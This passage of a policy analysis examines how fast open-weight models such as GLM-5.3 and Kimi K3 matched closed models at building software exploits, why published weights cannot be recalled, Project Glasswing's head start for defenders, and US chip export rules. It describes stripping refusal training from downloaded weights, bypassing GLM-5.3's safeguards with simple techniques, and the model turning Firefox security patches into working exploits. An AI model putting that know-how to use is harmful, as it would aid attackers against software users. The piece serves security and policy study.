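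Z.ai has not disclosed GLM-5.3's training data, so nobody outside the company can rule out distillation from Claude. But distillation is unlikely to explain the model's ability to build exploits, because only selected partners had access to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 blocked most security work. Z.ai says the ability grew through practice and reward, which is consistent with the large improvement over GLM-5.2 even if no Claude outputs were used. Distillation could more plausibly have contributed to the general programming skill that exploit building relies on.

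The distinction affects what a rule for Anthropic could have achieved. If Z.ai depended on Claude's answers, tighter checks on Claude's customers would have slowed it down. If Z.ai did the work itself, restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders some time but did little to change when an open-weight model caught up. The leakage rate in the equation for lending would then be close to zero.

### Duplicating the weights

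GLM-5.3 takes up about 753 gigabytes when stored at one byte per parameter, as large models often are. That fits on an ordinary external hard drive and takes about an hour and 40 minutes to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Running the model at a useful speed requires expensive hardware, but storing and sharing it do not.

| | Reproducing the ability | Duplicating the weights |
|---|---|---|
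| Who can do it | A few developers with skilled staff and a lot of computing | Anyone with enough storage |
| Time | Months | Hours |
| What they end up with | A different model with a similar ability | The same model |
| How the first developer can hinder it | By guarding its methods and limiting access to its model | Only by keeping the weights private |

CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 shows how little a user needs the developer once the weights are public. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service, so Z.ai could not see CAISI's questions or refuse to answer them. Anyone with suitable machines can run the model without an internet connection once they have the weights.

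Anyone trying to recall GLM-5.3 would first have to find the copies. Hugging Face counted 410,074 downloads in a month, but the number of people who have the model may be different, because one person may download the files several times and copies shared on a hard drive are not counted.

Users also change the model and share the result. The Hugging Face page lists 37 quantized versions, which store each number less precisely to save space, and three that users have trained further. A search for exact copies of the original would miss these because they are different files. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026) reports that versions without the safeguards were already circulating by the end of September. Le Fil IA publishes AI-written summaries, so this is weak evidence on its own, but people remove safeguards from open-weight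 models often enough to make the report believable.

A partial recall is useful in finance but nearly useless against people who want to keep a model. Suppose the authorities delete 99% of a model's 10,000 copies. If each of the 100 remaining holders gives the model to one new person a day, and the new holders do the same, there will be 12,800 copies after a week. By contrast, if 99% of a shadow bank's loans were called in, the remaining 1% could not grow back without new money from investors, who would by then be nervous.

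This happened on a smaller scale in 2023. Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly within about a week. Meta requested takedowns but could not get the copies removed.

Licence terms do not help much either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese researchers used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which the licence prohibited. A developer can sue someone it has identified, but it has no record of who is running its model or why.

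For most users, this independence is an advantage. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work, and rely on it because the provider cannot change or withdraw it. No one has found a way to offer legitimate users these benefits without also giving them to attackers.

### Safeguards built in before release

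Since a developer cannot supervise downloaded weights, any protection has to be built into them. The usual method is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. UK AISI explains that people with the weights can often reverse this training easily. Özcan and colleagues add that further training for a harmless purpose can weaken it by accident.

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model during training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material on dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of such material, which made the method far more durable than earlier ones. Filtering barely affected their performance on unrelated tasks. But the models could still use dangerous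 information included in a prompt, and they were about a hundredth of the size of GLM-5.3.

Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out specialised facts about pathogens without making a model much worse at other work, but writing exploits takes the same understanding of code as ordinary programming. Z.ai added most of GLM-5.3's exploit skill by training an existing model to solve problems, so filtering the original data might not have prevented it. Someone with enough skill and computing power could also use post-training to restore a missing ability.

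Built-in safeguards can, for now, make misuse harder in some subjects, but they do not restore the control a developer gives up by publishing the weights.

### How long the lag is

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, so an open-weight model took a little under five months to come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Measurements of the lag that cover more abilities range from two to seven months.

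UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, before GLM-5.3 came out. For each one, it looked for a closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. It used two kinds of test:

- The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as analysing a program or exploiting a website. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the closed models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from February, a lag of four months.
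- The second used simulated networks. One of them requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months.

UK AISI's range of four to seven months therefore reflects two kinds of task, not a margin of error. UK AISI gives the longer figure less weight because it had only a few networks to test on, and because a model may get stuck through poor planning rather than poor hacking. The equivalent range for open-weight models released between January and September 2025 was six to ten months. UK AISI warned that its results did not show whether open-weight models would match the big improvements from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. GLM-5.3 soon matched or nearly matched those improvements in exploit building.

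The research group Epoch AI combines many cyber tests into one index. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, place GLM-5.3 where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier. The scores appear in Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Epoch's cyber score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 | August | 160 |
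| GPT-5.5 | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 165 |

GLM-5.3 falls between a model from March and one from April. Epoch AI seems to get its six to seven months by counting back from October, when it published the comparison. Counting from August instead gives four to five months, close to UK AISI's lower figure. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

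*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index, which covers much more than hacking. It counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. No open-weight model had overtaken it by 3 December, and counting to that date gives a lag of 93 days.

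The extra 29 days are the time that had passed. A lag measured up to today grows daily until a better open-weight model appears, then drops, while a lag measured at release stays fixed. Both are useful, but Epoch AI's October figure and Raschka's 64 days aren't directly comparable because they measure the lag differently.

The lag also depends on the ability being measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of four months on its general index since January 2026, but about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of furniture assembly. An open-weight developer may concentrate on programming, as Z.ai did, and fall further behind in other areas.

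The choice of closed model can shorten the measured lag. Raschka counts only models that the public could use, so his method would exclude Mythos Preview. He notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For the spread of a restricted capability, the lag should be measured from the date the restricted model first has it.

Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models, for instance if developers train with those tests in mind. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and finds that public tests understate the lag by almost half, so a lag of four months could really be seven or eight. It adds that some private tests may overstate the lag, because they reach open-weight models through outside hosting companies that may run them badly.

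The cyber measurements differ less than their headline figures do. Most give a lag of four to five months when counted to the open-weight model's release, and a longer one for attacks that require many steps. The lag is shorter than in 2025, but the 2025 estimates came from different models and are too few to establish a steady trend.

An average across developers would also be misleading, because a capability becomes public as soon as one of them releases it. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the best American open-weight model on Raschka's index, on 1 December, 175 days after a closed model reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher, had already been available for almost a month, so a US rule that stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo would not have delayed public access to that level of general capability.

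## The head start given to defenders, and what happened when it ended

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, it gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. It wanted them to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 organisations had access at the start, and Anthropic expanded the programme in June. The defenders had a little under five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

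Glasswing's head start works very differently from a loan, but it is the closest thing to emergency lending that anyone has tried for AI. Anthropic had something scarce that other organisations needed and gave it to them to limit the damage from a danger they all faced, much as the Federal Reserve did for money market funds in 2008.

### How a head start differs from an emergency loan

| | Emergency loan | Head start |
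|---|---|---|
| When it helps | During the panic | Before attackers have the capability |
| Who must act | A central bank and the institutions in trouble | The people who maintain the software, then everyone who uses it |
| What limits it | How much the central bank is willing to lend | Skilled people's time, and the months before a similar model appears |
| Effect on those who receive no help | Often calms their investors too | Little, unless they install the fixes |

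The Federal Reserve could wait until investors were already leaving because the funds lacked cash, which it began lending a week after Lehman failed. A better model helps defenders much less if they get it only when attackers get a similar one. Someone still has to find each flaw, confirm that it is real, and write, test and release a fix. Users then have to install it, and Firefox alone has about 200 million of them.

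More computing power speeds up only some of these steps. Maintainers' time still limits how many flaws get fixed, whereas a central bank has no such limit. Suppose a program's maintainers can check and fix five reports a week. In a 20-week head start they will fix 100 flaws, whether the model finds 400 or 4,000. Finding 4,000 helps only if someone can pick out the worst 100.

One advantage of a head start over a loan is that its benefits can last. Once everyone has fixed a flaw, it stays fixed, but money market funds needed a second rescue in 2020.

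### What Glasswing found, and how much of it anyone fixed

By early June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The number they have fixed is mostly unknown, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products without announcing it.

Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports flaws to the maintainers. It publishes its totals on a dashboard and lists individual findings in a ledger. In November, the security company VulnCheck used the ledger to argue in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the project was failing. Of 37,966 findings, it counted only 217 marked as fixed. The partners' 10,000 come from a different search, so the 217 are not a share of that total.

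KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), from a German website about AI, compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's dashboard. The main numbers for 2 November were:

| Open-source findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms had checked | 6,376 |
| Findings reported to maintainers, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Findings with a published fix, according to the dashboard | 629 |
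| Findings marked as fixed in the ledger | 217 |

The dashboard's count of 629 includes every finding for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to Anthropic's report. This count, about one in eight of the flaws reported, is the better measure of whether software became safer.

VulnCheck also points out that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between September and November but recorded only 15 more fixes in the ledger. The dashboard again differs, showing that fixing was slow but had not stalled. It listed 421 findings with published fixes in September, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and 208 more about two months later.

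Anthropic's figures also require caution. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of checked findings were real, but the outside firms had checked only about 17% of the total, and the 94.2% includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Anthropic makes the model and VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities.

An organisation seems to fix security flaws much faster when it controls the whole process. Anthropic said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Those issues may have been easier to fix than flaws in public software, so the two totals are not directly comparable. But Anthropic's engineers could decide what to fix first and did not have to persuade volunteers to read their reports.

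### Why finding outruns fixing

Finding software flaws has become much easier. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the best models' scores on CyberGym, the flaw-finding test on which Z.ai also reported results, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. But people still have to check what the models find. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software and had reviewed about 6,000.

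The experience of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, shows why someone has to check reported vulnerabilities. In May its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, described five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos. After hours of work, only one proved to be a real vulnerability, and it was minor. He later received 45 more reports from Anthropic. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that 19 of the first 34 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. VulnCheck adds that the other nine were still awaiting assessment. Other projects may have more serious flaws left to find than curl does, but their maintainers have to do the same checking.

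Poor severity ratings make the problem worse. Garrity found that, where both ratings were available, Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. A maintainer with time for five fixes a week cannot easily tell which five matter most when nearly everything on the list is marked urgent.

Anthropic responded to its own backlog with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends reports without human review to maintainers who ask for them. By October it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports. Maintainers get the information sooner, but they have to check it themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* acknowledges that many projects already get more reports than they can handle, and recommends the service to those that are keeping up. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, because it was getting so many.

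A smaller project run by KIberblick took the opposite approach, checking every finding and attaching evidence that maintainers could reproduce before sending anything. It reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed about 80% of them. That rate is far better than Anthropic's, though the number of flaws is tiny. KIberblick says the checking takes time and limits how many flaws it can report, the same constraint Anthropic faces.

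In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with another access programme into three tiers, so that more defenders could use its models. Experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* welcomed faster discovery of bugs but thought fixing them was the real bottleneck. Wider access probably helps most where the new users can fix the software themselves.

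A backlog also gets riskier with time. By September, maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them. Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600. Some of that increase may be bookkeeping, since Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches. But if other researchers can find the same flaws, attackers with a good enough model can too.

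Someone who finds a software flaw usually tells the maintainer privately and publishes it after a fixed period, which pressures the maintainer to act. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that its 90-day period assumed two people were unlikely to find the same flaw independently. From January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. The limit remains seven days if attackers are already using a flaw.

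The shorter period makes sense for a flaw that attackers will soon find anyway. But it is harder on a volunteer who already has too many reports, and publishing a flaw before a fix exists reveals it to attackers who might not have found it. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require changes to a technical standard. It will also try to include a fix with each report, but none of these measures installs the fix on users' computers.

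### From published fix to working attack

The last delay, between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' machines, is called the patch gap. It complicates a head start, because every fix that defenders publish can also show attackers where the flaw was. Attackers have long used fixes to find flaws, but this used to take a lot of time and expertise.

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do the work instead. The set-up was meant to resemble an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), GLM-5.3 received a copy of Firefox, some simple tools and whatever was public on the day that version was released. The researchers told it to look for security fixes that had not yet reached users, which Mozilla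 labels as ordinary improvements in its public code. GLM-5.3 then worked without help.

The goal was a web page that could take a file from the computer of anyone who visited it. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each, and its fastest attempt took 12. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

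That price excludes most of what Epoch AI spent. The Firefox work cost more than $100,000 in total, or about $17,000 for each of six versions, including early tests and a realistic offline environment for running the attacks. An attacker starting from nothing might pay a similar amount at first, but each later attack would be cheap, and criminals can share or sell a working set-up.

Ament and colleagues give other reasons for caution. The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. The team reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so similar attacks should now be harder. GLM-5.3 failed against Google's Chrome browser, although the team spent around $100,000 trying. They do not regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They make no claim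 about whether open-weight models will help attackers more than defenders overall.

The result is still worrying, because anyone who fixes an open-source browser must eventually publish the fix. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but a fix published the day after one update could wait six days for the next, and GLM-5.3 needed two days at most. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and releasing them faster. Keeping the code private may not be enough for long, since AI is also getting better at working out what changed in a finished program. Anthropic has shown that Mythos could do this with Windows.

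The model's safeguards did not stop the task, which Epoch AI described as a security exercise, and no provider, including Z.ai, refused or blocked it. In Anthropic's simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

### The flaws of October 2026

The experiment shows what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3. Whether attackers are doing it is a separate matter, and much harder to establish.

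In the second half of October, researchers and companies disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to call the month "Black October". The flaws included PHP2Shell and one in GitLab, a service that many companies use to store and build their code. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) cautions that cryptocurrency firms have suffered large hacks for years, so this one is little evidence of new dangers. He also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists whom companies call in after an attack were under strain.

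By 9 November, VulnCheck had counted 93,450 entries for 2026 in the main public catalogue of software flaws, nearly twice the roughly 48,000 for all of 2025.

The danger depends on how many of these flaws attackers use. Suppose, for example, that they exploit 1.4% of the flaws disclosed each year. They would then exploit about 700 out of 50,000 flaws, or about 1,400 out of 100,000. Even if the share stayed the same, the number of exploited flaws would double when the total did. If the extra flaws were mostly too obscure for attackers to bother with, the share would fall. An early figure for 2026 might also be too low, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws disclosed in October.

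Counts of flaws do not measure harm, though. Attackers might use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands. Disclosure also usually lets somebody fix a flaw that was already in the software. A year with twice as many disclosures could leave software safer if users install the fixes quickly.

Attackers seem to have made little use so far of the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck has traced 442 catalogue entries to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have exploited, or 0.45%. VulnCheck concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the low rate could also mean that the head start worked and defenders fixed the flaws before attackers learned about them. Two cases are too few to show which explanation is right.

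Very little of this can be traced to open-weight models. Closed models find flaws too, and many of the people reporting flaws are defenders, who have every reason to use the best model they can get. Investigators can rarely tell from a finished attack which model helped to build it. If the attacker ran GLM-5.3 on a private machine, no provider has a record of the requests. Blanco's article *GLM-5.3* reports that, as of 6 October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a hosted model, because an attack made with a private copy would be harder to attribute.

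### Lambert's claim that the world would have been "more or less fine"

On 6 October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. He pointed to GLM-5.3, which had reached the same level as Mythos. Its weights had been public for more than a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He wrote that people who warned about open-weight models had in effect made a testable prediction, and that they were likely to be wrong.

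The October disclosures began soon afterwards. On 25 October, Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand asked on a podcast, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, whether they had been wrong. Five days later Lambert wrote that he still largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it, and stressed that he was not a security expert. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a period in which the whole software industry would have to change how it works, at considerable expense. He also thought he should have given more credit to people in AI safety who had described the danger in measured terms.

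Some critics had told Lambert that nobody serious ever predicted a true disaster. He replied with quotations from April. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". Anthropic had warned that the spread of such capabilities could severely harm economies, public safety and national security. Lambert found the writer Zvi Mowshowitz more reasonable. Mowshowitz had predicted chaos as attackers gained new ways into nearly all software. Lambert thought some chaos had arrived, but so far only for companies running large digital products.

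Lambert seems to be right on this narrow point, at least about Wiblin. But "severe" and "chaos" could also describe a costly year of emergency repairs, which is roughly what he now expects, so much of the disagreement is about wording.

Lambert and Saxe disagree more substantially about how much a working exploit helps an attacker. Lambert points out that finding the exploit is only one step, since the Firefox attack still requires someone to set up a malicious page and get people to visit it. Saxe was writing in July about GLM-5.3's weaker predecessor, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Saxe thinks that most criminal and state hacking is not held back by any single task, and that the danger is a model that helps with many of them. One person could then direct a team of AI agents through breaking into a network, staying there and spreading to other machines. Because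 attackers can run an open-weight model privately, they can do this without a provider watching.

Saxe's argument is a good answer to the idea that exploits alone do little harm, but it depends on models carrying out long attacks reliably. GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of the 13 long attacks in Irregular's test. A model with that success rate can help a patient attacker who can try many targets, but it probably can't replace a skilled team.

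A bigger weakness in Lambert's claim is that he uses what happened in September to judge what would have happened in April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, Glasswing's partners had been searching their software for almost five months, and other companies had been warned to prepare. If Mythos Preview had leaked in April, attackers and defenders would have started at the same time. A quiet September might mean that the danger was always modest, or that defenders had used their head start to remove the easiest targets. The public record isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because large companies probably made the most important fixes privately and never reported how many.

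A month was also a short time to wait, because criminals need time to learn a new tool and victims often discover a break-in long after it happens. Lambert had described the weeks since the release as the start of a real test, and the wave of disclosures that made him nervous came less than two months into it.

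## Chips and rented computing: the part of AI that does not copy freely

Anyone can download a leading open-weight model for almost nothing, but running it at full speed can cost more than $10,000 a day. Running it requires chips, memory and electricity, which cannot be copied the way the weights can. A government that has lost control of the weights may therefore still have some control over what people do with them.

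### What it costs to run Kimi K3

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The company's technical report placed the model slightly behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, as 吕 (2026) reports in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*. The download is about 1.56 terabytes in 96 files, according to ifanr's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026). It is about twice the size of GLM-5.3 but almost as easy to store and share.

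Running K3 is much harder. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them in 896 groups called experts. For each token it uses only 16 experts, and about 104 billion parameters in total. This saves a lot of arithmetic but hardly any memory, because the next token may need a different 16, so all 896 have to be ready in fast memory. ifanr calculates that just holding the files would take at least 25 Mac minis with 64 gigabytes of memory each, and the connections between them would be too slow for normal use. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models.

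*老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026) puts the price of that hardware at about 17 million yuan, or roughly $2.4 million, and its power use at nearly 45 kilowatts. For a smaller set-up, *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026) gives a minimum of about 2 million yuan, which would buy seven or eight accelerators at the same unit price.

Renting chips avoids having to buy them. In late November, one Nvidia B300 accelerator cost $7.19 an hour to rent, according to an index quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that price, 64 of them would cost about $460 an hour.

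| | One installation of K3 | 10,000 installations |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for the files | 1.56 terabytes | 15,600 terabytes |
| Accelerators | 64 | 640,000 |
| Power for the accelerators | 45 kilowatts | 450 megawatts |
| Rent per day | $11,000 | $110 million |
| Price to buy | 17 million yuan | 170 billion yuan |

A wealthy criminal group could afford the costs in the first column, but only a very large company or a state could afford those in the second, and either would have trouble hiding 450 megawatts of power use.

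The second column overstates the cost of 10,000 AI agents because one installation can handle many requests at once. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of output through its own service, so 10,000 agents that each write a million tokens a day would cost about $150,000 a day, plus a charge for the tokens they read. But Moonshot can see and refuse requests sent to its service. Someone who wants privacy has to pay for a whole installation, even if it sits idle most of the day.

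Smaller models are far cheaper to run. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) reports running Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model with about a hundredth of K3's parameters, on a single Nvidia H100 for about 31 hours at a cost of $102.

### Harms that need one copy and harms that need many

Limits on computing do little to prevent harms that require only one success. The Firefox exploits that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 cost about $1,000 each, and an exploit is a small file that criminals can share as easily as weights. Dangerous biology instructions can also be shared this way, so a model has to produce them only once. Removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing, and everyone else can then download the altered version.

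Other harms grow with the number of chips. An attacker breaking into thousands of networks at once needs agents working on each for hours, and a government using a model to read all its citizens' messages has to process new ones every day. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, worries most about models that can do AI research. Enough of these, running in parallel, could produce a more dangerous successor.

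Fraud falls somewhere in between. Suppose a criminal wants to send 10 million people a personal message and carry on a short conversation with each, using 2,000 output tokens per person. That comes to 20 billion tokens, or $300,000 at K3's price. A much smaller model could probably write the messages well enough for a fraction of that, so limiting access to the best chips would hardly help prevent it.

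| Harm | How much computing it takes | Would limits on chips help? |
|---|---|---|
| Building one exploit | About $1,000 worth | Hardly |
| Removing a model's safeguards | Very little | Hardly |
| Mass fraud | A lot, but small models may be good enough | A little |
| Thousands of long attacks at once | Many installations for days | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Probably a large data centre | Yes |

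### The chip rule of 19 November 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but until recently Chinese companies could rent the same chips abroad. In January 2009 BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore lawfully buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a company in Beijing that could not import them. The New York Times reported that one operator ran Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia, for the Chinese company Alibaba, according to The Business Times.

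The new rule is meant to close this gap. BIS (2026) describes its purpose as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of those companies count too.
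- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
- The rule also covers later changes of use, such as a data centre that buys chips for local customers and then offers them to Chinese ones.
- Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

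The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts companies based in the United States.

Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, enough for nearly 12 of the 64-chip installations Moonshot recommends. Fewer of the newer, faster chips are needed to reach the same total. Barnett estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The rule therefore hinders a company that wants to train a new model much more than one that wants to run a few copies of an old one.

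BIS also used the rule to abolish its control on exporting model weights, which it had not enforced since May 2025. That control applied only to closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Commerce can still try to restrict a single company's model by letter, as it did with Fable 5, but its general rules now focus on chips.

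### Slowing the next model

Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects this gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, The Business Times reports. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source said the release was delayed partly because American companies had improved their defences against distillation, and that the new rule could push it into 2027.

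These are forecasts from unnamed people, made a week after the rule took effect. The Moonshot forecast applies only if the company loses all its overseas computing, but the rule allows licences and smaller rentals. The market seems to have reacted. The rental price of a B300 fell 7% between the end of October and late November, though other causes could explain some of the drop. Asian data centres were also looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

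Releasing open-weight models less often would matter even if each new model was as good as before. Suppose an open-weight model is four months behind the best closed model at release, and closed models improve steadily. If the next open-weight model comes out six months later, the lag grows to ten months before then. If it comes out a year later, the lag grows to 16 months. The longer wait raises the average lag from seven months to ten, which would give defenders useful extra time.

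But this holds only if every leading open-weight developer slows down. Amazon, which published Ergo's weights in December, is an American company and can use as many chips as it can buy.

The rule also has almost no effect on models that are already public. Several foreign hosting companies, including Fireworks, Together AI and DigitalOcean, supported K3 from the day its weights came out, according to 张. The licence requirement depends on where a customer has its headquarters, not on which model it runs, so a criminal in Europe can still rent 64 chips and run K3.

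### Computing power and short-term funding

Computing power is the closest thing in AI to the funding that shadow banks depend on. The conduits of 2007 had to keep selling new short-term debt to repay the old. Similarly, someone running K3 on rented chips has to keep paying by the hour, and can't use the model once the data centre ends the contract. Regulators can also observe both funding and computing power. Large borrowers leave records with banks and funds, and Barnett suggests that inspectors could use satellite images, power infrastructure and supply-chain records to look for hidden data centres.

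Chip leakage also adds up more like leakage in lending than like the copying of files. If a rule keeps 100 chips out of a country and smugglers bring in 30, the country has 30 chips and the leakage rate is 0.3. No one can copy those 30 chips to make 300.

The similarity is much weaker for an operator that owns its chips. A money market fund that stopped buying a conduit's paper got its cash back within weeks, whereas Nvidia cannot take back a chip it has sold. The November rule reflects this, since the stated penalty for data centres that miss the 90-day deadline is losing access to future chips. Similarly, BIS guidance from May 2026 did not require genuine data centre operators to stop using or servicing the chips they already had, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

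Losing access to computing also does less lasting damage than losing funding. A conduit that could not sell new commercial paper defaulted unless its sponsor paid. But an AI model without chips can stay on a hard drive for a year and work as well as before when somebody finds new ones. A temporary shortage of computing can therefore delay misuse without permanently disabling the model.

Khawam argues that export controls on published models work only at the right chokepoints, and Barnett's analysis helps to identify them. A few factories make almost all advanced AI chips, using machines and memory from a handful of suppliers, so governments can track new chips much more easily than those already in use. Barnett also proposes that small customers rent chips in large data centres instead of buying their own.

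| Point of control | What a government can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and their suppliers | Follow or restrict most new chips | Other countries can build their own industry |
| Large data centres | Check big customers and cut them off | Small installations are below the threshold |
| Chips already sold | Trace some owners and deny them new chips | The chips keep working |
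| Published weights | Ask hosting companies to remove them | Private copies remain |

China is already building its own chip industry. According to 张, Huawei announced on the day K3's weights came out that its Ascend chips could run the model. The United States would therefore have little control over an installation that used those chips.

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that governments may need to halt advanced AI development, and he wants them to keep that option. His reasoning about chips also applies to more modest goals. It is much easier to stop people from training a dangerous model than to stop them from running it afterwards, when a few chips may be enough.

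### The same ability on fewer chips

Funding $100 of loans always takes $100, but the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. A control on computing that works now will therefore weaken even if nobody evades it.

Better methods reduce the training compute needed for a given level of performance, but estimates of how fast vary widely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) assumes a factor of three each year and cites an estimate of about six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and found a median factor of ten, but the results ranged from 2 to 400 and the researchers considered the method quite unreliable. Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 from several studies.

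Hardware also improves. *From AGI to ASI* puts the growth in computing power per dollar at about 1.5 times a year. If a model costs $100 million to train today, the two trends together would reduce the cost of matching it as follows:

| Yearly reduction in computing needed | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | $22 million | $4.9 million | $1.1 million |
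| Factor of 6 | $11 million | $1.2 million | $140,000 |
| Factor of 10 | $6.7 million | $440,000 | $30,000 |

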